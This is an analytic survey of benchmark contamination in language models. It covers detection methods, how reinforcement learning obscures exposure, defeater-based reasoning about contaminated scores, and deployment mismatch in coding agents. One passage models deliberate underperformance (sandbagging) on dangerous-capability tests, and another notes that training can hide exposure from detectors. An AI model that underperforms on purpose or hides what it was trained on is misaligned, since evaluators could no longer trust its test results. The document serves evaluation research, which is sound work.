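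That figure is not a reliable estimate of exposure. Reddy M and Karmakar put the chance of supplying the missing word without exposure at about 0.002%, which assumes that the model picks words at random from its vocabulary. But a good reader can often work out a missing word from the rest of the question, and a hidden choice from the other three. To find the real false-positive rate, a tester would have to try the same prompts on new questions. DeepSeek-R1's results also suggest that the scoring program may have misread its replies. The model never supplied an exact word or choice, but it had the highest rate of partial matches, at 76.6%. Reddy M and Karmakar interpret this as a distinctive form of memory, but they also report that the model answered only 29% of the questions correctly in another experiment, where the other five models scored between 53% and 83%.

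### Comparing scores with those on a reference set

Another family of tests ignores memory and looks for a score that is higher than it should be. The tester compares the benchmark (B) with a reference set of similar items that the model is unlikely to have seen (R). Since R may be easier or harder than B, the tester also needs comparison models that have seen neither. The estimated inflation is

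$$(S_B - S_R)_{\text{suspect}} - (S_B - S_R)_{\text{comparison}}$$

where S is a score. If the suspect model scores 80% on the benchmark and 70% on the reference set, and the comparison models average 75% and 71%, the estimate is 10 − 4, or 6 points. ConStat, by Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), is a performance-based test of this family. The tester needs only the models' answers.

The error rates depend on the number of items and the size of the inflation. With 500 items in each set, scores around 80% and an exactly known difference in difficulty, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would detect a true inflation of five points about 60% of the time and one of ten points about 98% of the time. In practice, the tester must estimate the difference in difficulty, which makes detection less reliable.

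Choosing the reference set is the hardest part. If it is too similar to the benchmark, exposure to the benchmark may raise the scores on both. In the MuSR experiment, training on half the stories raised the score on the other half almost as much, so the unseen half would have been useless as a reference. If the reference set is too different, the scores may differ because the two sets test different skills.

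A reworded benchmark is a very similar reference set, so it can reveal whether a model depends on the exact wording but not whether it depends on a learned method. When Reddy M and Karmakar reworded 100 MMLU questions, average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4%. When they replaced names in the questions with descriptions, it fell to 54.5%. But having to work out who or what a description refers to would make a question harder for an unexposed model too, and they had no such model for comparison.

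*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead compares a model's scores on intact and damaged questions. In the intact condition, one copy of the model passes the question unchanged to another copy, which answers it. In the damaged condition, several copies each delete parts of the question, rewrite the rest and add irrelevant material, and another copy answers from their versions. Song and colleagues argue that the damaged versions shouldn't lead to higher scores than the intact question unless their fragments trigger a memory of it. They found higher scores in several models. But the comparison uses only 100 questions, so each score has a standard error of four or five points. Several rewrites may also raise scores without contamination, since one may express the problem more clearly than the original.

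### Comparing items from before and after the training cutoff

Items published after a model's training cutoff can also serve as the reference set. A sharp drop in score at the cutoff suggests that the model had seen the older items. The tester needs dated items and a reliable cutoff for every stage of training, since developers may fine-tune a model on newer text than they used in pretraining.

AIME, an American mathematics competition, has new problems every year. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on the 2024 and 2025 problems for three of the smaller reasoning models that DeepSeek released in January 2025, shortly before that year's competition. All three did better on the 2024 problems, and the largest gap was 62.8% against 44.4%.

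An 18-point drop is weak evidence of exposure. Each year has only 30 problems, so the standard error of the difference may be as large as 13 points, and the 2025 problems may have been harder. Another model in the same work, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored 10.8% on the 2024 problems and 2.5% on the 2025 ones. After fine-tuning on reasoning examples from outside the benchmarks, it scored 23.5% and 24.8%, so the 2025 problems looked harder only before fine-tuning. A convincing test would need many more problems, as well as comparison models whose exposure to both years is known.

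This method misses exposure that helps equally with old and new items. It can also make ordinary ageing look like contamination, because a model may do worse on new software questions if its training data doesn't cover the latest version of a library.

### How reasoning training weakens the evidence

Reasoning models write out long chains of steps before they answer. Developers usually fine-tune them on worked solutions, then apply reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues tested ten detectors on such models. They split each of six benchmarks in half and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ordinary reasoning examples plus one half of the questions, with worked answers from a stronger model. They then applied reinforcement learning on only clean problems. A tester wouldn't know which worked answers a developer had used, so the detectors examined eight of the model's own responses to each question.

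Before reinforcement learning, LiRA was the best detector, with an average AUC of 0.89, while Min-K% Prob had an AUC of 0.75. LiRA compares the model's probabilities with those of a reference model and assumes that the tester has data similar to the training data. After a short period of reinforcement learning, LiRA's AUC fell to 0.80 and Min-K% Prob's to 0.61. By the earlier formula, at a 5% false-positive rate, sensitivity falls from about 54% to 33% for LiRA and from about 24% to 11% for Min-K% Prob. With more training, several detectors that use no reference model fell to about chance.

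The scores remained inflated after clean reinforcement learning. The exposed Qwen model averaged 45.6%, while a model that was never exposed averaged 40.5% after the same training. Wang and colleagues put the inflation at 7.1 points, but they subtract the score of an unexposed model that had no reinforcement learning. When both models have had it, the difference is 5.0 points, down from 8.8 before reinforcement learning. The Qwen model therefore lost some of its advantage along with some of the evidence for it. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the inflation fell only from 7.4 to 6.3 points.

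Wang and colleagues trace the weaker signal to a common feature of reinforcement-learning algorithms that keeps each update small. In their experiments, this feature brought the model's confidence on exposed and unexposed questions closer together, while further fine-tuning on clean examples did not. A developer could use this to hide exposure, or might erase the evidence unintentionally.

Exposure at the end of training was even harder to detect. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned four finished reasoning models on half of each benchmark, again with worked answers. Their average scores rose by 2.7 to 11.8 points, but most detectors were close to chance, and even LiRA averaged only about 0.60. The models' confidence had risen by similar amounts on both halves, so a detector that compared the halves had little difference to measure. Gains that spread to unseen items therefore make exposure harder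 to detect and harder to correct for by dropping the exposed items.

Questions used in reinforcement learning itself leave a different kind of trace. Pretraining and fine-tuning teach a model to make particular texts more probable, whereas reinforcement learning rewards it for reaching a correct answer by any route. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, propose a detector called Self-Critique, based on the idea that a model rewarded on a question settles into one way of solving it. The tester asks the question, shows the model its own answer and asks for a different solution. For both answers, the tester records the model's uncertainty at each token:

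$$H_t = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

Here p(v) is the probability that the next token is v. If the two sequences of uncertainty values are very similar, the model has probably kept to the same route, and the tester flags the question. The tester can estimate H_t from the probabilities of the three most probable tokens at each step, without the full set.

Across two mathematics competitions and two sets of logic puzzles, Self-Critique had an average AUC of 0.70 on one model and 0.64 on another. Five older detectors averaged between 0.42 and 0.59. An AUC of 0.70 implies detecting only about 18% of exposed problems at a 5% false-positive rate. Each competition result also depends on only 15 exposed and 15 unexposed problems, so the standard error of its AUC is about 0.09. Self-Critique improves on the older detectors for this stage of training but is not accurate enough to rule out exposure.

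### What a negative result is worth

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has seen a benchmark and applies a test with a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 5%. These figures are invented, but the sensitivity is generous compared with that of the detectors above. Among 1,000 such models, 500 would be exposed. The test would flag 300 of these, along with 25 of the 500 unexposed models.

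$$P(\text{exposed}\mid\text{flag}) = \frac{300}{300+25} \approx 92\%$$

$$P(\text{exposed}\mid\text{no flag}) = \frac{200}{200+475} \approx 30\%$$

A flag makes it very likely that the model was exposed, but a clean result still leaves almost a one-in-three chance that it was. If the test's sensitivity were 11%, as estimated for Min-K% Prob after reinforcement learning, a clean result would lower the probability of exposure only from 50% to 48%.

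A finding of "no contamination" means little unless the tester also reports how often the test detects contamination that is present. That rate depends on the kind of exposure. A test might detect 60% of exact copies but hardly any translations, so a clean result would be almost no evidence that the model hadn't seen translations.

*Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses Min-K% Prob to support its claim that its datasets were largely absent from the models' pretraining data. Even at the average AUC of 0.72 that Shi and colleagues reported, a clean result for a single text would lower a 50% probability of exposure only to about 45%. Combining results from many texts would give stronger evidence if the tester also had similar texts that the models had certainly not seen. The paper also states the decision rule backwards, treating a high average log-probability as a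 sign that a text was not in the training data. If the researchers ran the test that way, they counted the texts most likely to have been in the training data as clean.

Oren and colleagues note that a failure to detect exposure is not direct evidence of its absence. But they had planted test sets in a model and measured how many copies of a test set their method needed to detect it, so they could conclude that the public models probably hadn't seen most of the benchmarks more than two to ten times. This gives readers an upper limit on one kind of exposure.

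### From contact to effect

Most of these tests can at best show that a model was exposed to a benchmark. Singh, whose *LeakScale* experiment measured the effects of exposure directly, treats whether exposure occurred and whether it changed scores as separate questions. Wang and colleagues found that, in short runs, adding benchmark questions to the reinforcement-learning data made no significant difference to scores compared with clean data, so a detector could correctly report exposure that had little effect. They also found that adding worked answers at the end of training raised scores by up to 11.8 points but left hardly any trace.

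For a finished model, comparing benchmark scores with scores on a reference set, such as items written after the training cutoff, comes closest to measuring the effect of contamination, because it estimates score inflation in percentage points. ConTAM, the method Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues used to relate overlap to scores, also estimates inflation in points, but it requires the training data and can misclassify easy items as exposed. Reference sets have a similar weakness, because misjudging their difficulty distorts the estimated inflation.

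Wang and colleagues ask developers to release more intermediate versions of their models, which would let outsiders compare scores before and after each stage of training. But a stage usually adds useful data besides any test items, as it did for Soofi S, so isolating the effect of those items requires a second training run without them.

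## How a conclusion should change when contamination is discovered

An evaluator who learns that a model saw the test, or probably did, must still decide what to conclude from its score. The philosopher John Pollock studied reasoning in which new information can make a conclusion unreasonable without casting doubt on the original evidence. He called such information a defeater and distinguished two kinds.

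### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

Suppose an object looks red to you, and you conclude that it is red. A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny that conclusion, such as the person who painted the object telling you that it is white. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the connection between the evidence and the conclusion. Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, gives the example of learning that red lights are shining on the object and can make things look red when they are not. You then have reason to doubt that the object would look red only if it were red, but no reason to think that it isn't red, since red objects look red in red light too.

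Contamination undercuts a benchmark score in the same way. Suppose a software firm expects a coding agent to do well on its tickets because the agent scored 80% on a benchmark, then learns that the benchmark's bug reports and fixes were in the training data. The firm now has reason to doubt that only a capable agent would have scored 80%. But capable agents also score highly on tests they have seen, so the discovery should not leave the firm more pessimistic than it was before seeing the score. A rebutting defeater would be a trial in which the agent resolved only 60 of 200 tickets that the firm's staff had already closed.

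An undercutting defeater affects only beliefs that depend on the evidence it undermines. If the firm's confidence comes from a successful trial on its own tickets, contamination of the public benchmark gives it no reason to change its mind. Scott Sturgeon argues that undercutting defeaters work only in combination with a belief about what one's original belief is based on, and that Pollock's account omits this condition. Casullo (2018) rejects the criticism in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*. The dispute could matter for a manager who has forgotten why she trusts the agent, but not for the firm that ran its own trial.

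Some criticisms of a score don't fit clearly into either category. If the tests accept bad fixes, the agent never solved some of the items, so the premise that it solved them is false. *Pollock's Conception of Defeasible Reasoning and the Criticism of Arguments* (2020) argues that Pollock's two categories omit important ways of attacking an argument, and pointing out faulty scoring might be one. Pollock could reply that "the agent solved this item" is itself a conclusion drawn from the passing tests, and that bad tests undercut that inference.

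Contamination comes in degrees, so the comparison with red light is also too simple. Contamination may affect 30 items out of 500, and those only slightly. By 2001 Pollock held that a weak defeater can act as a "diminisher", which lowers the justification for a conclusion without removing it. He had previously thought that a defeater either defeats an argument or leaves it untouched.

He also described a kind of undercutting defeater that suggests how to calculate the reduction. Suppose you know that most agents scoring 80% are capable, and infer that a particular agent with that score is too. Learning that it saw the test items beforehand defeats the inference if the proportion of capable agents is different among those that score 80% after seeing the items. You should then use that proportion instead.

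### The discount in numbers

In this example, a model is capable if it would resolve at least 70% of new bug reports, and a score is high if it is 80% or more. All the probabilities are invented. Without contamination, a capable model has a probability of 0.8 of scoring high, and an incapable one 0.05. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a high score favours capability, is 0.8/0.05, or 16. An evaluator who began with even odds would be 94% sure that the model is capable after seeing a high score.

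Exposure helps both kinds of model, but it helps the incapable one more. Suppose the probabilities under contamination are 0.9 and 0.5. The ratio is then only 1.8, and even odds move to 64%. If the evaluator is unsure about contamination and gives it a probability c, the ratio is

$$LR = \frac{0.9c + 0.8(1-c)}{0.5c + 0.05(1-c)}$$

When c is 0.6, this ratio is 0.86/0.32, or about 2.7, which raises a probability of 50% to 73%. Averaging the two ratios directly would give 7.5, which is much too high.

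| Chance of contamination | Chance the model is capable after a high score | After a low score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94% | 17% |
| 10% | 90% | 17% |
| 30% | 82% | 17% |
| 60% | 73% | 17% |
| 100% | 64% | 17% |

Even a small chance of contamination greatly weakens a high score as evidence of capability. A 10% chance lowers the ratio from 16 to 8.5. An incapable model hardly ever scores high without exposure, so when such a model gets a high score, contamination quickly becomes a likely explanation.

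The evaluator needs some basis for c. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) calculates it from a Bayes factor B, which is how many times more probable the test results are if the model was exposed than if it was not. Starting from a 50% chance of contamination, the result is B/(1 + B), so a Bayes factor of 1.5 gives 60%. The paper treats this result as an upper bound on c because its method yields an upper bound on B. The 50% starting point is an assumption, although the paper calls it neutral. An evaluator who started at 10% would reach only 14% from the same data, and a high score would then leave her 88% sure of capability instead of 73%.

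Pollock held that an argument is as strong as its weakest premise or step, and rejected the idea that its strength behaves like a probability. A hundred independent premises that are each 99% probable have a joint probability of only 37%, yet an engineer will readily calculate the size of a girder from a hundred measurements. If the five premises behind the firm's conclusion are independent and each is 90% probable, the chance that all five hold is 59%, whereas on Pollock's principle the argument is as strong as any one of them. The probability is more useful to a firm that must weigh costs against benefits, because the firm needs to know how often such an argument would fail.

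### When contamination and capability are related

The calculation assumes that capable and incapable models are equally likely to have been exposed. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, found that this assumption fails across models of different ages. Newer models tend to be more capable and are more likely to have been trained after a benchmark was published. In one set of 12 models, 9 of 11 benchmarks had no model old enough to serve as a clean comparison. In another set of 69, the few clean models were so weak that the estimated effect of exposure on GSM8K changed from positive to negative depending on how the researchers averaged it.

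Suppose that 80% of capable models and 40% of incapable ones are exposed to the test. If a model is equally likely beforehand to be capable or incapable, the overall chance of contamination is still 60%, but a high score now makes the evaluator 79% sure that the model is capable, instead of 73%. If 40% of capable models and 80% of incapable ones are exposed, perhaps because developers of weak models are more tempted to train on the test, a high score makes the evaluator 67% sure.

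The relationship between capability and exposure matters more once contamination is certain, because the discovery is then itself evidence about capability. If capable models are twice as likely as others to be exposed, the discovery doubles the odds that the model is capable, and the evaluator is 78% sure that it is after combining this with the high score. If capable models are half as likely to be exposed, she is 47% sure, slightly less than before she had any evidence. In that case contamination is weak evidence against capability (a rebutting defeater) as well as a reason to trust the score less (an undercutting defeater).

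Xiao and Cheng's findings favour the first pattern for models of different ages. But they concern the opportunity for exposure, which depends on dates, so we can't infer from them which pattern holds among similar models released in the same year.

### Low scores on an exposed test

Some tests are meant to rule a capability out. A developer might test whether a model can break into computer networks and release it only if it scores low. Contamination is less of a worry here, because a model that had help and still failed probably can't do the task. On the figures above, 50% of exposed incapable models score low but only 10% of exposed capable ones do, so a low score favours incapability by 5 to 1. Without exposure, the percentages are 95% and 20%, which gives a ratio of 4.75 to 1. The two ratios are this close only because of the invented figures, but a low score counts against capability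 whenever capable models are less likely to get one.

A low score still leaves a 17% chance that the model is capable, which may be far too high if the capability is dangerous. The true chance could be higher, because a capable model can score low for reasons unrelated to exposure. The tests may reject correct solutions, as OpenAI found in many SWE-bench Verified items. The testers may also have elicited the capability poorly, for instance by giving the model too few attempts or the wrong tools.

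Readers can seldom check how hard the testers tried, because only 13% of the documents examined in *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) report an elicitation budget. That figure is rough, since outside coders who applied the paper's manual agreed poorly (median weighted kappa of 0.21, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a fault of this kind would produce a low score whatever the model can do. The probability of a low score is then 0.37 for an exposed capable model and 0.65 for an exposed incapable one. If an exposed model was equally likely to be capable or incapable before the test, a low score reduces the probability that it is capable from 50% to 36%. Without the possibility of a fault, that probability would fall to 17%.

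Deliberate underperformance makes a low score even weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability, because only a capable model can hide one. If 30% of capable models would fail on purpose, a capable model scores low with probability 0.37 and an incapable one with probability 0.5, so a low score reduces the chance that the model is capable only from 50% to 43%. If more than 44% would fail on purpose, a low score would be evidence of capability. Exposure might make this worse by helping a model recognise the test. A developer who wants to rule out a dangerous capability therefore needs evidence that the scoring works, that the testers tried hard enough and that the model did not underperform on purpose.

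### Discarding the score

An evaluator could respond to contamination by ignoring the score altogether. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) come close to this position in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible because nobody can adequately model complex systems such as human beings mathematically. They answer the objection that benchmark scores are rising by arguing that one can rarely rule out contamination, which weakens the inference from score to capability.

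Contamination is an undercutting defeater because it removes the support that high scores gave to the view that models have general intelligence. This is enough to answer someone who cites those scores against the claim that such intelligence is impossible for machines. But it doesn't support the impossibility claim, which still depends on the argument about complex systems. Taking contaminated scores as evidence that models lack general intelligence confuses an undercutting defeater with a rebutting one, which is evidence that a conclusion is false.

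Discarding a high score makes sense when it is the only evidence, a mistake would have serious consequences and a new test is easy to run. In other cases it can waste useful information. With the invented figures, a high score still favours capability by 1.8 to 1 when contamination is certain, and a low score is at least as strong evidence against capability as it was before.

The evaluator may also have to act before better evidence arrives. Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, separates deciding what to believe from deciding what to do. You can pick either of two picnic sites when the evidence for them is evenly balanced, but a doctor whose evidence is evenly balanced between two diseases may do best to treat neither, since the wrong treatment could be worse than none. Similarly, a firm choosing between two agents for low-risk work loses little by relying on a weak score, while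 a hospital might do better to wait.

### Discounting the score

An evaluator who discounts a contaminated score still uses it, but lowers it or places less confidence in it. If she knows the share of items that were exposed and the average effect of exposure on them, she can subtract the product of the two from the score, but she usually knows neither. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) proposes a way to estimate the share. The evaluator applies a detection score to the benchmark items, to items the model has certainly seen and to items it has certainly not seen. If the average is 0.7 for the seen items, 0.3 for the unseen items and 0.5 for the benchmark, the benchmark lies halfway between them, which suggests that about half its items were exposed.

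The method then allows for sampling error and reports a lower bound on contamination. With 1,000 items in each group and 95% confidence, the bound in this example would be about 20%. This would show substantial contamination, but a buyer who wants to rely on the score needs an upper bound, to know how bad the contamination could be.

Comparing accuracy on the most and least exposed items overstates the effect of exposure if the exposed items are easier. To correct for this, *Excess Separability* (2026) proposes measuring each item's difficulty by the share of older or verifiably clean models that solve it, then resampling the two groups so that they are equally hard. Evaluators should publish the effect before and after resampling, along with a list of the models used to measure difficulty. Esposito and Zhang argue that if exposure falls mainly on easy items, much of the valid information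 left in a contaminated benchmark comes from the hard items, so evaluators should give more weight to results on those.

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, apply a much harsher discount. They let four base models keep writing after answering a test question. They counted an item as leaked if a model wrote out the full question, any answer options and the reference answer, none of which were in the prompt. They recalculated each model's score with every leaked item marked wrong. The average score of Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last. The other three models lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points.

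The researchers call the new score conservative, and it is a poor estimate of what ERNIE would have scored without exposure. It assumes that ERNIE would have failed every leaked item, including easy ones. Their figures also make it possible to calculate how ERNIE did on the remaining items:

| Benchmark | Items leaked | Original score | Leaked items marked wrong | Remaining items only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
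| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100.0% | 3.7% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | 86–87% |

ERNIE did almost as well on the remaining items as on the whole test. This doesn't rule out a score inflated by contamination, because only six HumanEval problems remain, the training data may have included items that the model didn't reproduce, and training on some items can improve performance on others. The true clean scores could lie almost anywhere between the last two columns. ERNIE fell to last place because it had the most leaked items, so its rank doesn't show that it is the weakest of the four models.

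In the "Silicon Bureaucracy" paper, Song and colleagues propose leaving the score uncorrected and publishing a measure of confidence beside it. This confidence falls as the gap grows between the model's benchmark performance and its performance on an ideal uncontaminated test. A buyer might then prefer a model whose score is slightly lower but deserves more confidence. They would still use benchmarks, and they regard producing correct answers in a fixed format as a useful skill in itself.

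The proposal is sensible, but we should lose confidence when we don't know how large the gap is, rather than when the gap is large. If we knew that a score was exactly ten points too high, we could subtract ten and rely on the result.

Their audit, which compares scores on damaged and intact questions, doesn't measure the gap either. It counts any improvement on the damaged questions as a violation, though chance alone would produce violations in about half the models. Five of 12 models improved with one damaged version and 10 improved with eight, but 10 was the highest count in nine settings. One Qwen model scored 0% on 100 multiple-choice questions in five consecutive settings and then 54% in the next. Guessing would get some questions right, so the software probably failed in those five settings. Someone would have to test the audit on models known to be clean before a buyer could rely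 on it.

### Keeping only the ranking

If contamination raises every model's score by the same amount, the scores are too high but the ranking is still correct. Xiao and Cheng defend rankings on this basis. They compared 47 public models on 3,691 original items from four benchmarks and on paraphrases of the same items. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. When they used newly written items instead of paraphrases, the correlation was 0.972.

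The method also detected known contamination. Models that other researchers had deliberately fine-tuned on test items gained an average of 18.7 points on the original wording relative to the paraphrases, while models fine-tuned only on legitimate training data showed no gain. On GSM8K, two of the contaminated models fell 10 and 17 places in the ranking when scored on paraphrases. In a simulation, contamination had to favour half the models by about 16 points on half the items before the overall ranking changed much.

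But a buyer usually has to choose between a few models with similar scores. Let I be the number of points that contamination adds to a model's score. Model A is better than model B on a clean test only if

$$S_A - S_B > I_A - I_B$$

If A scores 80 with 10 points of inflation and B scores 78 with 2, their clean scores are 70 and 76, so B should rank above A. The method used by Xiao and Cheng can reliably detect differences of about 3.4 to 5 points, so it could miss enough contamination to reverse a two-point lead. The high correlation is probably also partly due to the wide range of ability among their 47 models, which date from the time of Llama 3 and Qwen1.5.

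Exposure can differ greatly among current models. Qin and colleagues found that 80.1% of GSM8K's items had leaked in ERNIE, compared with 0.8% in DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. ERNIE's average was 5.2 points higher than the second-placed model's, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base, so its lead would disappear if contamination had inflated its average by about five points more than MiMo's. A ranking is therefore most reliable when the models had similar training or the gaps between them are large. A firm also can't tell from a ranking whether even the best model is good enough to use.

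Giving every model the same practice before the test can correct some rankings, but it usually requires a separate set of training examples. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) avoids the need for one by using one example from the benchmark and then reinforcement learning on the remaining questions, which also serve as the test. Rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, agreed much better afterwards. But the practice equalises familiarity with the type of task, so a model that had memorised GSM8K's answers could keep its advantage.

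### What restores support

Evidence of contamination need not weaken a score permanently, because new information can defeat that evidence too. In an example from Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning*, you have seen only white swans and conclude that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, tells you that some are not. Then Simon, whom you trust, tells you that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark undercuts Herbert's testimony, so your original conclusion is reasonable again.

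A measurement showing that exposure had little effect can also restore a benchmark score's value as evidence. Suppose an experiment shows that exposure raises an incapable model's chance of a high score only from 0.05 to 0.08 and leaves a capable model's chance at 0.8. The likelihood ratio is then 10, and an evaluator who sees a high score can be 91% sure that the model is capable, even though contamination is certain. The experiment has to resemble the actual case, because the effect of exposure varies with the model, the type of question and the stage of training.

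A clean result from a detector usually restores less confidence. In the previous section's example, a clean result lowered the probability of contamination from 50% to 30%. With the figures used here, that would raise confidence after a high score only from 76% to 82%.

A fresh test provides a new reason for the conclusion without repairing the old score. How much the two scores together support the conclusion depends on how they are related. Pollock points out that two people who report the same event usually give you a better reason to believe it than one does, but not in a community where people confirm each other's statements only when they are making things up. Likewise, a second benchmark drawn from the same exams as the first may share its contamination.

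If the fresh test is independent and has a likelihood ratio of 16, a high score on it makes the evaluator 94% sure, and adding the contaminated score raises this only to 97%. The test also has to be clean when the model takes it. *Benchmark Contamination* distinguishes at least five types of contamination and concludes that a private set of questions addresses only one of them.

### Why a contaminated score is not an upper bound

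A contaminated score is an upper limit on deployed capability only if exposure can never lower a score and nothing else has lowered it. If either condition fails, an agent that scored 80% could resolve more than 80% of new bugs.

Exposure can lower a score when a model applies remembered material to a task that has changed. Qin and colleagues describe a report in which Kimi K3.1 stated rules from the hidden tests of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, as if they were part of the instructions. When a task was changed to contradict such a rule, the model kept following the old one. A model that has memorised a benchmark's mistaken answers will also lose marks once someone corrects them.

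Other errors can also lower a score by more than contamination raises it. Suppose exposure adds 6 points to the agent's score, but faulty tests reject enough correct fixes to remove 10. The agent scores 80% but would have scored 84% on a clean test with accurate marking. It might do even better on the firm's tickets if they are easier than the benchmark's bugs, or if the firm gives it better tools than the testers did.

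## When deployment tasks and systems differ from those tested

A score can be accurate and uncontaminated and still mislead a firm whose tickets or setup differ from those in the test. To predict how the coding agent will do on a ticket, the firm needs a reference class of past cases, and it could choose one in many ways.

### One ticket, several success rates

The logician John Venn described the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Everything has an indefinite number of properties, so it belongs to an indefinite number of classes. Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with consumption. Both statistics can be correct, but John Smith, an Englishman with consumption, belongs to both groups, so one statistic suggests he should avoid Madeira and the other suggests he should go.

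Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher who identified probabilities with long-run frequencies, proposed using the narrowest class for which one can compile reliable statistics. Suppose a new ticket asks for a change to the firm's old, private billing system, and the work will take several days. The firm has records of how the agent did on earlier tasks (the numbers are invented):

| Class | Past tasks | Resolved |
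|---|---|---|
| All coding tasks | 2,000 | 80% |
| Tasks in an old private codebase | 200 | 55% |
| Tasks of several days | 50 | 40% |
| Tasks of several days in an old private codebase | 10 | 30% |

Reichenbach's rule excludes the 80%, because the firm has usable statistics for narrower classes. But it doesn't settle the choice between 55% and 40%, since neither of those classes contains the other. The firm also can't calculate the rate for the overlap from those two figures, because the agent could have resolved all ten of the tasks in the last row, or none, without changing either figure. The last row describes the ticket best, but three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 60%. The rule doesn't specify how much data makes a statistic "reliable", so the firm has to decide.

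Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem affects every interpretation of probability that gives real guidance about what to expect, not only the frequency interpretation. Treating probability as a purely personal degree of belief avoids the problem, but only because it places no constraint on which belief to hold. Hájek holds that probabilities are always conditional, so the ticket has no single true probability of success. Its probability can be 55% given an old private codebase and 40% given several days of work, without conflict. He concedes that the question of which number to act on remains open.

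A firm with many tickets is in a better position than John Smith. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that making many predictions at once eases the problem, although statistics alone can't solve it for an individual case. The firm needs forecasts that are right on average over the year's tickets and within the groups it cares about, not the true probability for each ticket. It can check these averages against results.

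### Correcting for a different mix of tasks

If the test and the firm's work contain the same types of task in different proportions, the firm can correct the score. Let p_k be the agent's success rate on type k in the test, and w_k that type's share of the firm's work. The expected success rate in use is

$$U = \sum_k p_k w_k$$

Suppose the agent resolves 90% of short tasks and 40% of long ones. If short tasks make up 90% of the test, the score is 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 40, or 85%. At a firm where short and long tasks are equally common, the agent will resolve 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 40, or 65%. The agent's success rate on each type of task is the same in both settings, so the 20-point gap comes entirely from the firm's larger share of long tasks.

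The correction makes the score less precise because it gives more weight to the types with the fewest test items. If the test has 500 items, only 50 are long, and the 40% score on them has a standard error of about seven points. The corrected score of 65% then has a margin of error of about seven points, compared with three for the original score.

It also requires tasks of the same type, such as long tasks, to be as hard for the agent in the test as they are at the firm. If the firm's long tasks are mostly in an old private codebase and the test's are not, 40% is the wrong rate to use. Dividing the tasks into narrower types would help, but each type would then contain fewer items, which is Reichenbach's difficulty again.

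Reweighting cannot correct for a type of task that the test lacks. Suppose 40% of the firm's tickets are short, 40% are long and 20% require the agent to question a customer before it starts. If the test has no items of the third type, the firm knows only that the agent will resolve between 52% of all tickets (if it resolves none of the third type) and 72% (if it resolves all of them). A larger test made up of the first two types would not narrow this 20-point range.

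The firm first has to notice that a type is missing, which may not be clear from a benchmark's name. Diddee and colleagues point out that a "poetry" benchmark may contain no haiku. A language model judge rated 89% of their search tool's top 20 results relevant for academic subjects such as law or marketing, but only 56% for concrete requests that people bring to a model, such as tips for winter gardening. Some of that difference may come from the search tool, but the researchers also suggest that benchmarks contain few items for such specific uses.

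### Passing the tests and passing review

A benchmark and a firm may also have different standards for the same task. SWE-bench Verified counts a bug as fixed if automated tests pass. In an open-source project, a maintainer reads the proposed change (a pull request, or PR) and decides whether to merge it into the project's code.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the benchmark's tests with maintainers' judgments of the same patches. Four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches, 265 of which had passed the tests. Five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, had written the patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 bug reports. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each patch, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests because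 the agents had not been told to write any.

Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjusted rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark score. Before the adjustment, the difference was 34.9 points. The counts imply that about 56% of the models' attempts passed the tests, while the maintainers would have merged about 21%.

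A firm whose reviewers are as strict as these maintainers can expect roughly the unadjusted rate for an agent's first submission. The adjusted rate is better for comparing agents with people, but it depends on a baseline of only 47 patches. Sampling error alone could put the true baseline anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and the adjusted gap anywhere from roughly 18 to 30 points. METR's standard error for the gap, 2.7 points, does not include the baseline's sampling error.

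The maintainers rejected patches that had passed the tests for different reasons. Some patches didn't fix the bug, so the tests had marked an unsolved item as solved. Others fixed it but broke something else, or were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Patches rejected for verbosity or ignoring conventions did what the benchmark asked, but the maintainers' task was different. The distinction matters when comparing models. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests on 60 of the 95 bug reports and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 51, but the maintainers would have merged hardly any more of Opus's patches because its extra passes were mostly poor-quality code.

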